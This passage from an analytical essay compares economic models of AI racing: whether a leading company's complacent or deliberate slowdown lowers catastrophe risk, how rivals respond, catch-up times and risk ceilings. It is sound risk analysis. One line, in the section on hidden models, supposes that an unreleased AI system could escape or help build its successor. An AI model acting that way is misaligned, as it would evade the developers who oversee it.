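| Continues at full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | 25% |
| Slows down and serves customers | 25% | 5% | 70% | 66% | 20% |
| Slows down and drops safety research | 25% | 0% | 75% | 92% | 40% |
| Moves computing power from customers to safety, without slowing | 50% | 30% | 20% | 41% | 11% |
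| Slows down and moves the spare power to safety | 25% | 30% | 45% | 29% | 7% |

The complacent slowdown helps, but much less than moving the same amount of computing power from customers to safety without slowing down. Doing both is best, but if this company could do only one, it should choose more safety research.

The third row shows the danger of a quiet life. If managers stop worrying about rivals and also neglect safety, the slowdown makes a catastrophe more likely. This can happen even if they keep doing some safety research, because a fall in its share from 5 percent to about 2.4 percent is enough to cancel the slowdown's benefit.

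Gan finds a similar gap between two one-year pauses in capability research, each starting at its best time. Moving the freed computing power into safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 55 percentage points, compared with 12 when all computing power goes to customers.

### Does safety knowledge grow without more chips?

Even the customers-only pause helps because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. His example is what a company learns from studying the models it has already released. A company that gives safety research no chips would still learn about safety half as fast as usual.

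Slower progress may be safer even if nobody spends more on safety. A company that keeps the same model in use for longer can learn more about how it fails, and researchers elsewhere can study it too. Some safety work is also theoretical. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* relays Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on safe AI is harder to divide among many people than work on unsafe AI, and gains less from extra computing power. If he is right, safety research depends more on time than on computing power, so a slowdown would help it.

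But the figure of one half is a guess, and a company can collect millions of conversations with customers and learn little about safety from them if it assigns nobody to study them. The assumption is most doubtful for a company that slows down without caring about safety, which is also the kind of company it helps most.

The assumption matters less if the company keeps its safety research unchanged. In the second row of the table, safety keeps its 5 percent of computing power, and knowledge grows at the usual rate no matter how much of that knowledge comes from dedicated research. The 5 percent is a plausible starting point. Gan cites an Anthropic figure that safety used about 6 percent of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026, which would be somewhat less than 6 percent of its total computing power.

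Gan may also be too pessimistic in assuming, in his main scenario, that a company that always gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety learns at the same rate even as its total computing power grows. If more chips meant faster learning, the customers-only pause would cut the probability of catastrophe by about 17 points instead of 12.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

One objection to slowing down is that researchers can't learn to control a kind of model that doesn't exist yet. A weak model may never try to deceive its developers, so methods that work on it may fail on a stronger one. Stronger models can also do some of the safety research. Amodei argues that today's models already make that research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

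In the extreme case, safety knowledge would grow only when capability did. Researchers would then learn nothing about safety from extra months with the same model, and halving capability research would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 77 percent, as it would with no safety learning.

A milder version of the objection is about when to slow down more than whether to. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds that in many cases the best plan is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, the developer could study the dangerous system itself.

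Gan tests this by varying the start of a one-year pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety:

- If safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to pause is still the beginning.
- If half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies by the end, the best start moves to month 2, but waiting until then gains almost nothing.
- If both are true, the best start is month 9. The pause then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 48 points, compared with 45 if it starts immediately.

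Even when both parts of the objection hold, pausing at the beginning gets most of the benefit. Knowledge gained early can reduce more of the danger because more of it still lies ahead, and this makes up for much of what researchers lose by working with weaker models. If they wait for a better model to study, that model will also be more dangerous.

Amodei's point also gives some support to slowing down now. If current models have already made safety research much more productive, researchers have plenty to do before they need stronger ones. They could keep using the current models while a slowdown delayed the next.

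### Do chips pile up during a slowdown?

A company that pauses research may keep adding chips. It can then move much faster when it resumes, so the final delay is shorter than the pause. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start delays the final model by only 5.2 months.

Faster progress afterwards isn't necessarily more dangerous. Gan considers a one-year pause in which nobody learns anything about safety. Waiting adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, but the company then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which removes 0.20. The pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points. But a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company is waiting with a more dangerous model.

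This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If moving twice as fast makes each step more dangerous, for instance because the company has less time to test each model, rushing to catch up could cancel the benefit of the pause. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends.

The company could use the extra chips to serve customers, though, instead of for capability research. After a year's pause it has four times as many chips, so it can resume at its old pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at 9 percent if the company spends the year entirely on safety research, then resumes at its old pace with safety at its usual 5 percent.

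The chips might also not pile up. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the company does, but a company doing less research would eventually buy less of it. That could take years, since companies order much of their computing power well in advance.

A complacent leader would most likely use its new chips to serve customers. If it suddenly felt threatened, it could move many chips back to capability research and make up for lost time. Anthropic, for one, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to different uses.

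### Could faster progress be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that faster technological development can lower total risk. Once a dangerous technology exists, stopping development is not safe. Further development can bring technical solutions sooner, and it makes society richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. The paper concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high.

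Part of this repeats the state hazard argument that faster development means less time at each dangerous level. But in their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration that affects all sectors alike, so safety technology speeds up too. A leading AI company that slows capability research but not safety research changes the balance between the two. Their argument applies better to a company that slows both.

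They also allow that acceleration can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds danger. A complacent company with no plan to spend more on safety as it gets richer is arguably a small example of such a policy failure.

Bostrom argues for speed on different grounds, asking what would give people alive today the longest and best lives. He counts the 170,000 deaths each day against waiting. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, building it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent.

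When safety research can reduce that chance, waiting may be worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favor launching earlier, because a short wait is enough when progress is fast, and people die waiting for very little extra safety when it is slow. But if the risk is extremely high and safety barely improves, he finds that the launch should never happen.

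A complacent slowdown looks poor by this standard because safety progress is slow. But a delay can shorten people's lives and still make a catastrophe less likely. In the forum version of his paper, Bostrom says he had planned to analyze which timing would minimize existential risk but left that for future work.

Waiting also has a risk, because a catastrophe such as a war or pandemic could strike before advanced AI could help prevent it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the risk of launching. In the model, it is best to launch when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes.

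Judging by Gan's numbers, other dangers would rarely outweigh the benefit of slowing down. The complacent slowdown takes four extra months and raises the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 25 percent to 34 percent in the high scenario, or from 75 percent to 80 percent in the low one. Other catastrophes would cancel out even the smaller gain only if their combined risk reached about 1.6 percent a month, or 17 percent a year.

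## If the leader slows, do its rivals slow too?

In most models of AI racing, rivals slow down only a little. In Gan's model of three equally advanced companies, one company almost stops its capability research, and the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. They finish only about two months later than they would otherwise. Rivals that fear a catastrophe enough may hold back more once they catch up with the leader.

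A company pushes harder when extra effort would do more to improve its chance of winning. When two companies are level, a little more research can decide the race, so both are under pressure to push hard. When one is so far ahead that extra effort would barely change either one's chances, both can ease off. But a leader that slows down gives up some of its lead, which increases the pressure on both.

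### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins.

Companies also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A company with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

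Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, everyone knows it, and enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win:

- If the follower lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth 0.3.
- To win, the follower would have to choose a safety level just below 0.3. It would then have a 30 percent chance of an outcome it values at 1, which is also worth 0.3.

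The follower has nothing to gain by taking more risk. But if the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, letting the leader win would be worth 0.4 to the follower and beating it would be worth almost 0.5, so the follower would cut its own safety and win.

In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the leader can give up twice its lead only because the follower takes some precautions too. Rivals take more precautions when they mind losing less. If enmity were 1, the leader could give up only its lead of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent.

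*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner has to give away half and every company values the donations as much as its own profits, the promise halves enmity. The leader in the example could then choose full safety.

This is good news for a leader that slows down deliberately. A complacent leader would use up its lead in the same way, but it wouldn't gain any safety if it spent the time serving customers. The model also has each company choose only once, so a follower can't react when the leader slows down.

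### Two companies and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race in which two companies respond to each other throughout. Each chooses how fast to improve its models, from not at all to some maximum speed, and can change that speed at any time. A safety threshold represents the highest level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than a company's models can improve at full speed.

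There is no risk of disaster while the best model is below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk, which can grow as the model advances further. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

Until then, a company with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

Here α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together. There is no replacement effect, since better AI models always bring in more money. A leader in this model therefore slows down only because it fears a disaster, not because it is comfortable.

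Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior, which they call racing and pacing. In racing, both companies always go at full speed. In pacing, a leader that isn't too far above the threshold slows down and waits for the follower, which goes at full speed until it catches up. Both then advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

Even in the cooperative pattern, the follower slows down only after it has caught up with the leader. The frontier still slows in the meantime, because the follower is behind it, but the leader loses its whole lead.

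Whether each pattern can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this danger as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard. Let g be the threshold's speed as a fraction of the maximum speed.

| Effective hazard | Pattern that can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
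| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, racing is better for them even if each could trust the other to pace.

The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to the threshold speed, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the hazard it avoids is greater than that, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, at least for a while.

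Both cutoffs assume that a company cares only about its own profits. If it also counted the harm to everyone else, it would be more willing to slow down.

### Is it worth slowing down first?

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and the threshold rises at half the maximum speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The leader is exactly at the threshold and earns about 35 percent more than the follower. The table gives the present value of the leader's expected profits as a multiple of its initial yearly profit, taking the model's unit of time as a year. Fudenberg and Koh report the first two values for a hazard of 0.9, and the others follow from their formulas.

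| Effective hazard | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows, but the rival never does | Leader slows, and both pace once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.3890 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3219 | 0.3699 |

At a hazard of 0.9, the leader would gain 7 percent by slowing down if its rival later slowed down too. If the rival kept racing, the leader would lose 1.5 percent, because it would get a short period of safety, lose its lead and then have to race anyway. It therefore won't slow down if it is sure that its rival will never stop racing.

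But the leader doesn't need much trust in its rival. With these numbers, slowing down is worthwhile if the leader sees at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will pace after catching up. At a hazard of 1.2, slowing down is worthwhile whether or not the rival paces.

Slowing down costs the leader this little only because its lead is small. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that earned more than about 2.4 times as much as its follower would do better to race forever than to slow down at once, even if it knew the follower would pace later. A larger lead takes longer to close, and in this example the leader's profit doesn't grow until the follower has caught up. This reverses the complacency argument, in which a larger lead makes a company more willing to slow down.

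It also gives the follower a reason to hurry. If the follower slowed down too, the leader would have to wait longer for it and would be less willing to wait at all.

A complacent leader is likely to do what the third column describes, because it would speed up again once its rival got close. A rival that expects this has no reason to pace afterwards. If the leader could convince its rival that it would keep pacing once they were level, both would be better off at the two higher hazards.

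The companies can also deter each other from speeding up by threatening to race forever in response. Neither then gains by speeding up first, as long as pacing together is worth more than racing together. But if the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing even in the pacing pattern. If it slowed down, safety would take too long to catch up, and the leader would be in danger the whole time without earning any more.

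*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of a catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. Every company faces the same risk whoever deploys first, so the risk doesn't affect a company's decision about when to deploy its AI. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40 percent either way. The expected values fall to 60 and 12, but coming first is still worth five times as much.

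The argument works if a company can't change the risk by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh's follower is roughly in that position, since its models are behind the frontier and add no danger, and it always races. But a leader can lower the risk by slowing down.

### Hidden models

Companies find it harder to hold back if they can hide their best AI models. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that a company's progress stays secret until it releases the result. A company can then break an understanding to go slowly, building a lead before its rival notices. By the time the rival starts racing too, it can't catch up.

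At low hazards, companies don't pace even if models come out immediately. At high ones, they can pace however long the delay is. In between, there is a longest delay at which pacing can survive. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and the other numbers are the same as before:

- At a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives if the delay is shorter than the time a racing company needs to more than triple its profit, with its rival standing still.
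- At a hazard of 0.6, the delay must be shorter than the time it needs to raise its profit by about a fifth.

The longer companies keep models to themselves, the more they have to fear a disaster before they will trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could report on unreleased models. Their reports would help a company show its rivals that it has really slowed down.

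In their model, a hidden system creates no risk and earns nothing until its release. A real hidden system could escape or help build its successor before release, so secret progress is probably both more dangerous and more tempting than they assume.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information makes a race more dangerous. With two companies, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither company knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67 percent if both companies know both capabilities, because companies that discover they are close cut their safety to win.

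The two results differ because the companies in Armstrong's model choose only once. They can learn that the race is close, but they can't check whether a rival is holding back and respond if it isn't. Real AI companies can respond, and they already know the race is close, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide.

### One of three companies stops

Gan measures how much one company's restraint achieves when three companies start in equal positions. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research and puts 5 percent into safety. If none has a catastrophe, one wins a commercial prize and all three keep the rest of their business.

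Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning the prize, but doesn't guarantee it. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. In a three-company race, a company a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

In the table, one company limits its capability research and the other two choose what is best for themselves. The last column shows the outcome if a rule held all three to the same limit. Without a limit, each company puts 50 percent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

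| Limit on capability research | What the other two choose | Catastrophe if one company follows the limit | Catastrophe if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Most of the fall from 75 to 57 percent comes from the restrained company, which almost stops adding to the danger. If the other two had carried on at 50 percent, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent. Their response lowers it by only another four points.

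The rivals slow down a little because each now has about a 50 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent. They therefore have more to lose in a catastrophe, and another month's head start raises their expected earnings by a smaller proportion.

The restrained company's chance of winning falls to about 1 percent, but the other two still finish, in about 20 months instead of 18.

### Why a common rule does so much more

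A company deciding whether to slow down weighs the danger it would avoid against what it would lose by finishing later. In Gan's model, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Three costs make up this figure:

- 0.0025 for having to wait longer for its profits
- 0.005 because a catastrophe would also destroy its two rivals' stakes, which it doesn't count
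- 0.075 for the damage to its chance of winning the prize

If all three companies follow a common rule that maximizes their combined value, none loses ground to the others, and the only drawback of slowing down is the delay itself. The rule also counts the stakes of all three companies. A month of delay is therefore worthwhile for a thirtieth of the safety benefit that a racing company would require.

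The rule that brings the risk down to 6 percent is extreme. It cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power and stretches an 18-month process to 69 months. If the rule could delay the companies by at most a year, the best limit would be 7.7 percent, which would lower the risk to 47 percent. That is still lower than the risk when one company stops almost completely by itself.

Companies wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to follow the same limit, because each would gain by breaking it. In Gan's model, companies choose a fixed research share at the start, so they can't punish a rival that cheats, whereas companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

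These figures, like Gan's earlier ones, are illustrative. He sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose a research share of 50 percent, so we can't learn from the model whether real companies race that hard. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent.

### What if the company that slows is really ahead?

Gan's three companies start out even, so the restrained company has no lead and falls behind as soon as it slows down. A company with a lead could slow down for a while and still finish first.

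Gan's formula for the contest gives an idea of how much a lead would relieve the pressure. Compare what a company gains from another month's head start, relative to what it already expects to earn, with what it would gain if all three were level:

- A lead of one month makes almost no difference to anyone.
- A lead of one year reduces the gain by 16 percent for the leader and 6 percent for each follower.
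- A lead of three years reduces it by about three quarters for the leader and more than half for each follower.

With these numbers, no company in late 2026 is far enough ahead to slow down. Leads on public models are weeks or a few months, and even a one-year lead would barely affect how hard the followers tried. If being first mattered more than Gan assumes, a company with a modest lead would be more secure, but evenly matched companies would also race harder.

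Rivals can speed up when one company slows down. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth three times the business that each company keeps anyway, and at that ratio the others don't respond to a very small slowdown. If the prize is worth less than three times as much, they speed up slightly. If one company drops out, the other two speed up when the prize is worth less than the business each of them keeps.

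This happens because one company's withdrawal turns a three-way contest into a closer one between two. Each remaining company has a better chance of winning, and effort changes its chances most when they are near 50 percent, so it has more reason to try harder. But each company also has more to lose, which outweighs the added incentive when the prize is large but not when it is small.

A leader can also hope for a better response from one serious rival than from several. With only two companies, a slight slowdown by one always leads the other to slow down, whatever the prize is worth. With four, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times the business each company keeps.

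### Would fewer companies race less?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, and spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely.

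If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Consolidation has the opposite effect, because fewer, larger companies would spend more of the same total on safety.

When there are enough companies, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, every company loses 200 if there is one, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. A company that was certain to win would expect to lose 20. But if it stayed out and others built AGI, it would expect to lose 80. Even a one-in-four chance of winning would reduce that expected loss to 65, so it joins the race.

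Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the number of companies also affects whether extra resources make AGI safer or more dangerous. More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. In a crowded market they make it more dangerous, but with only a few companies they can make it safer by leaving more to spend on safety. Limiting computing power in a concentrated industry might therefore make AGI more dangerous.

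Their results are also more hopeful about one company's restraint. According to an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them teach, a company that convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This finding concerns companies that make such a commitment, which a complacent leader does not.

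In other models, too, having fewer companies is usually safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1 and everyone's capabilities known, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two companies and 83 percent with five. With more companies, the top two are likely to be closer in capability, so the leader can slow down less for safety before it loses its lead.

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. He assumes that the total danger stays the same and is spread across the companies, however many there are. If each company instead stayed as dangerous as it is when there are three, the risk with two would be about 56 percent, still lower than with three. The risk is almost the same when one of three companies nearly stops, because in this model nearly stopping has almost the same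 effect as leaving.

Consolidation that removed the leader's closest rivals would probably slow the frontier more than one company's restraint would. But a merger between two companies near the frontier could combine their chips and researchers and put the new company further ahead. Whether it then slowed down would depend on how secure its leaders felt and how they used the extra resources.

### Where the models disagree

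The four models use different meanings of "slowing down", which explains some of the disagreement.

| Model | Who competes | What each company chooses | What rivals do when one company holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number, at different levels | How much speed to give up for safety | Let the leader win if its lead is large enough or enmity is low |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two, level or with one ahead | Its speed at every moment | Catch up, then pace if they fear a disaster enough |
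| Gan | Three, all level | A fixed share for capability research | Slow down a little, or speed up if the prize is small |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Slow down if the commitment is credible |

In Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models, a company that gives up speed automatically gets more safety, which fits a deliberate slowdown. In Gan's model, the computing power freed by slowing down goes to customers, which is closer to what a complacent leader would do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the companies do, so a slowdown helps by giving it time to catch up.

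The models also differ on whether progress in safety makes companies more willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that it does. If safety progress raised the threshold from 50 to 90 percent of the maximum speed, the cutoffs in their example would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Companies would give up little speed by staying below the threshold, so they would do so even if the hazard were small.

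In Gan's model, safety progress makes companies race harder. If every company had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, they would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. The model has no safe level of capability, so better safety makes going fast less dangerous but doesn't give companies a point at which to stop.

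Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whether companies and outsiders can agree on what level is safe. If they can, a leader could wait at that level and its rivals would know what it was waiting for. If they can't, it is hard to tell a company that has paused for safety from one that has fallen behind.

None of the four models includes the replacement effect or learning between companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds this learning to a model of a leader and a follower. When the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy, so it may slow down too without meaning to. This effect ends once the follower takes the lead.

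## What if a less careful company takes the lead?

A slowdown can backfire if it lets a less careful company take over the frontier. Whether to accept that danger depends on the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe at full speed, its risk if it slows down, and the risk if a successor leads instead. Slowing down pays if the added chance of losing the lead is below

(fast risk − slow risk) / (successor's risk − slow risk).

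Suppose the leader's risk is 20 percent at full speed and 10 percent if it slows down, and the successor's risk is 40 percent. Slowing down then reduces risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below (20 − 10) / (40 − 10), or one third. At exactly one third, slowing down gives a two-thirds chance of a 10 percent risk and a one-third chance of a 40 percent risk, which averages to 20 percent, the same as at full speed.

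The table shows the highest chance of losing the lead at which slowing down still reduces overall risk. It keeps the risk of moving fast at 20 percent and assumes that a deliberate slowdown cuts that to 10 percent and a complacent one only to 18 percent.

| Successor's risk | Deliberate slowdown | Complacent slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | Any chance | Any chance |
| 25% | 67% | 29% |
| 40% | 33% | 9% |
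| 80% | 14% | 3% |

The risk of being overtaken is a reason against slowing down only if the successor would be more dangerous than the leader at full speed. Otherwise, slowing down reduces risk no matter how likely the leader is to lose its place. A complacent slowdown gains so little safety that a more dangerous successor could cancel the benefit much more easily.

The rule counts only the added chance of losing the lead because a leader at full speed may lose it too. If the chance of losing it at full speed is already 25 percent, the limit in the first example falls from 33 to 25 percentage points, since the leader's caution helps only in the cases where it would have stayed ahead.

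The rule also counts only the company in front, although a follower could cause a catastrophe too. It treats losing the lead as final, although the old leader could speed up and retake it. And it ignores what the winner does with an AI that works as intended. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts the misuse of such an AI to dominate everyone else as a separate catastrophic risk. Someone who fears such misuse more from the successor than from the leader should raise their estimate of the successor's risk, which lowers the limit.

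### How long does the leader have?

The chance of losing the lead depends partly on the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt before a follower caught up. Gan works this out for two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*, but his leader and follower are generic roles, so the arithmetic also works for companies.

A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from or copying the leader. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion is therefore fast when the gap is large and slows as the follower catches up, so the last few advances have to come mostly from the follower's own research.

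His starting figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the American companies halted. The group thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

Let G₀ be the gap when the leader halts, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The catch-up time is

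T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader. For it to need 12 months to catch up, diffusion must supply about 80 percent of its speed and close 13 percent of the gap each month. Its own research supplies the other 20 percent. The halt then goes like this:

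| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap, in months of the leader's old progress | Follower's speed, compared with the leader's old speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

Without diffusion, a follower that kept its old speed would close the gap in six months.

The 80 percent figure is calculated from two rough judgments, the length of the lead and the time China would need to catch up, and it changes a lot with either. If China still needed a year to catch up, diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of China's speed if China were four months behind and 58 percent if it were eight months behind.

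### A copier and a real competitor

In the full version of Gan's model, the number of chips keeps growing and AI speeds up research. The follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same level of capability. The leader could match that pace with 1.7 percent of the computing power it puts into research at full speed. So the follower resembles a small company that relies mostly on other people's discoveries.

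OpenAI and Google are very different from that. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't depend on diffusion, a six-month lead allows a halt of only 4.4 months. The follower catches up in less than six months because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. A three-week lead allows a halt of slightly less than three weeks.

Diffusion helps more against open-weight developers. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, was about three months behind in December 2026. If it relied on diffusion for 80 percent of its progress, it would need about six months to catch up with a leader that halted. How much it relies on American models is uncertain, though. If it does most of its own research, it would need closer to three months.

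### How slow is too slow?

A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader's new speed is v, the gap drifts toward

(v − a) / δ.

If v is less than a, this is negative, so the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader finishes first. In the six-month example, that happens if the leader drops below about 20 percent of its old speed.

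A leader at half speed therefore stays ahead of that follower, but with less room for error. The gap shrinks from six months toward about 2.2 months, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months toward seven. A complacent company could see that it was still ahead and not notice that it had much less time to respond to a surprise.

In the full model, the leader can stay ahead by putting only 0.86 percent of its computing power into capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it puts in 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The common rule that cut the risk to 6 percent for three companies allowed them to put in only 0.06 percent. A follower not bound by that rule would overtake them after about 14 months.

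A company that loses the lead can still finish first. In one of Gan's examples, the leader pauses for three years and the follower passes it. The original leader still finishes first, less than four months after it resumes, because the follower now has nobody to copy and far less research capacity of its own. A temporary lead matters more if a company can use it to do something decisive before either finishes.

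### Slowing down with a less careful follower behind

Gan simulates a leader with a less careful follower six months behind it. The follower always goes at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at its usual level of safety research. A catastrophe can begin at either company, and the danger ends when one of them reaches the final level of capability.

The table gives the probability of catastrophe in his high-risk scenario, in which the leader alone, at full speed, would have a 75 percent chance of causing one. The percentages for the leader and follower may not add up exactly because of rounding.

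| What the leader does | Catastrophe | Begins at the leader | Begins at the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Pauses for a year and moves everything to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Pauses for a year and moves capability research to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Cuts capability research to 2.5% and keeps safety at 5% | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| Cuts capability research to 0.85% and keeps safety at 5% | 72% | 13% | 59% |
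| Cuts capability research to 5% and raises safety to 25% | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Keeps its monthly hazard below a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |

Slowing down still reduces risk when the follower is less careful. A pause lowers the risk by nine points even if the leader moves all its resources to serving customers and does no dedicated safety research for the whole year. If the leader uses the pause for safety instead, the risk falls by 51 points.

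The fourth row is a long complacent slowdown. The leader does little capability research, serves its customers and leaves safety research at its usual share. The total risk is 57 percent, much lower than with racing, but this is about as slow as such a leader should go. If it cuts capability research further, to 0.85 percent, it keeps its lead until it finishes, but the total risk rises to 72 percent. The leader's part of that risk falls to 13 percentage points, while the follower's rises to 59 because the follower has years to move up through the dangerous levels.

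The break-even rule would miss this. The follower never takes the lead in that case, yet it causes most of the danger.

These probabilities depend on the scenario. If the leader's risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a race carries a 28 percent risk. If the dangerous stretch takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best-timed pause for safety leaves a 49 percent risk, compared with 87 percent in a race. The simulations also fix the follower's path in advance, so they leave out rivals that choose to slow down in response.

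### Why a risk ceiling makes things worse

One policy in the table sets a ceiling on the leader's monthly hazard. The leader slows down only as much as it must to stay under the limit, and it moves the spare computing power into safety research. The ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when there is no follower, but raises it from 80 to 97 percent when a follower is racing behind.

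The leader slows down at a bad time. Early models aren't very dangerous, so the ceiling doesn't constrain them and the leader advances quickly through the lower levels. It reaches the ceiling only when its models are already highly capable, and then it has to advance very slowly.

The follower has no ceiling. It learns quickly by copying a highly capable leader and comes within six weeks of catching up. It then spends a long time near the most dangerous levels with much less safety knowledge than the leader. Its share of the risk rises from 13 to 47 percent.

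A pause at the start works better because the follower catches up while both have relatively weak models. The leader then resumes with a year of extra chips and safety research, pulls away, and finishes before the follower spends long at the dangerous levels.

A rule that AI research may use only models at least several months old has a similar problem. It also slows the leader mostly at the end. The rule lowers the risk to 68 percent when there is no follower, but the risk is 87 percent when there is one.

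The AI Futures Project prefers limits based on risk, partly because they slow companies down late, when more capable AI could help with safety research. But it concedes that spending more time at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or distill the leader's models. It would also loosen the American limit if China sped up, whereas the ceiling in Gan's simulation is fixed. His result is best read as a warning about a fixed ceiling that binds only the leader.

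Complacency is also a risk. A leader that relaxed late, when its lead looked largest, would slow down at about the same point as a company under a ceiling, but probably without doing the extra safety research.

### If the danger doesn't end when the leader finishes

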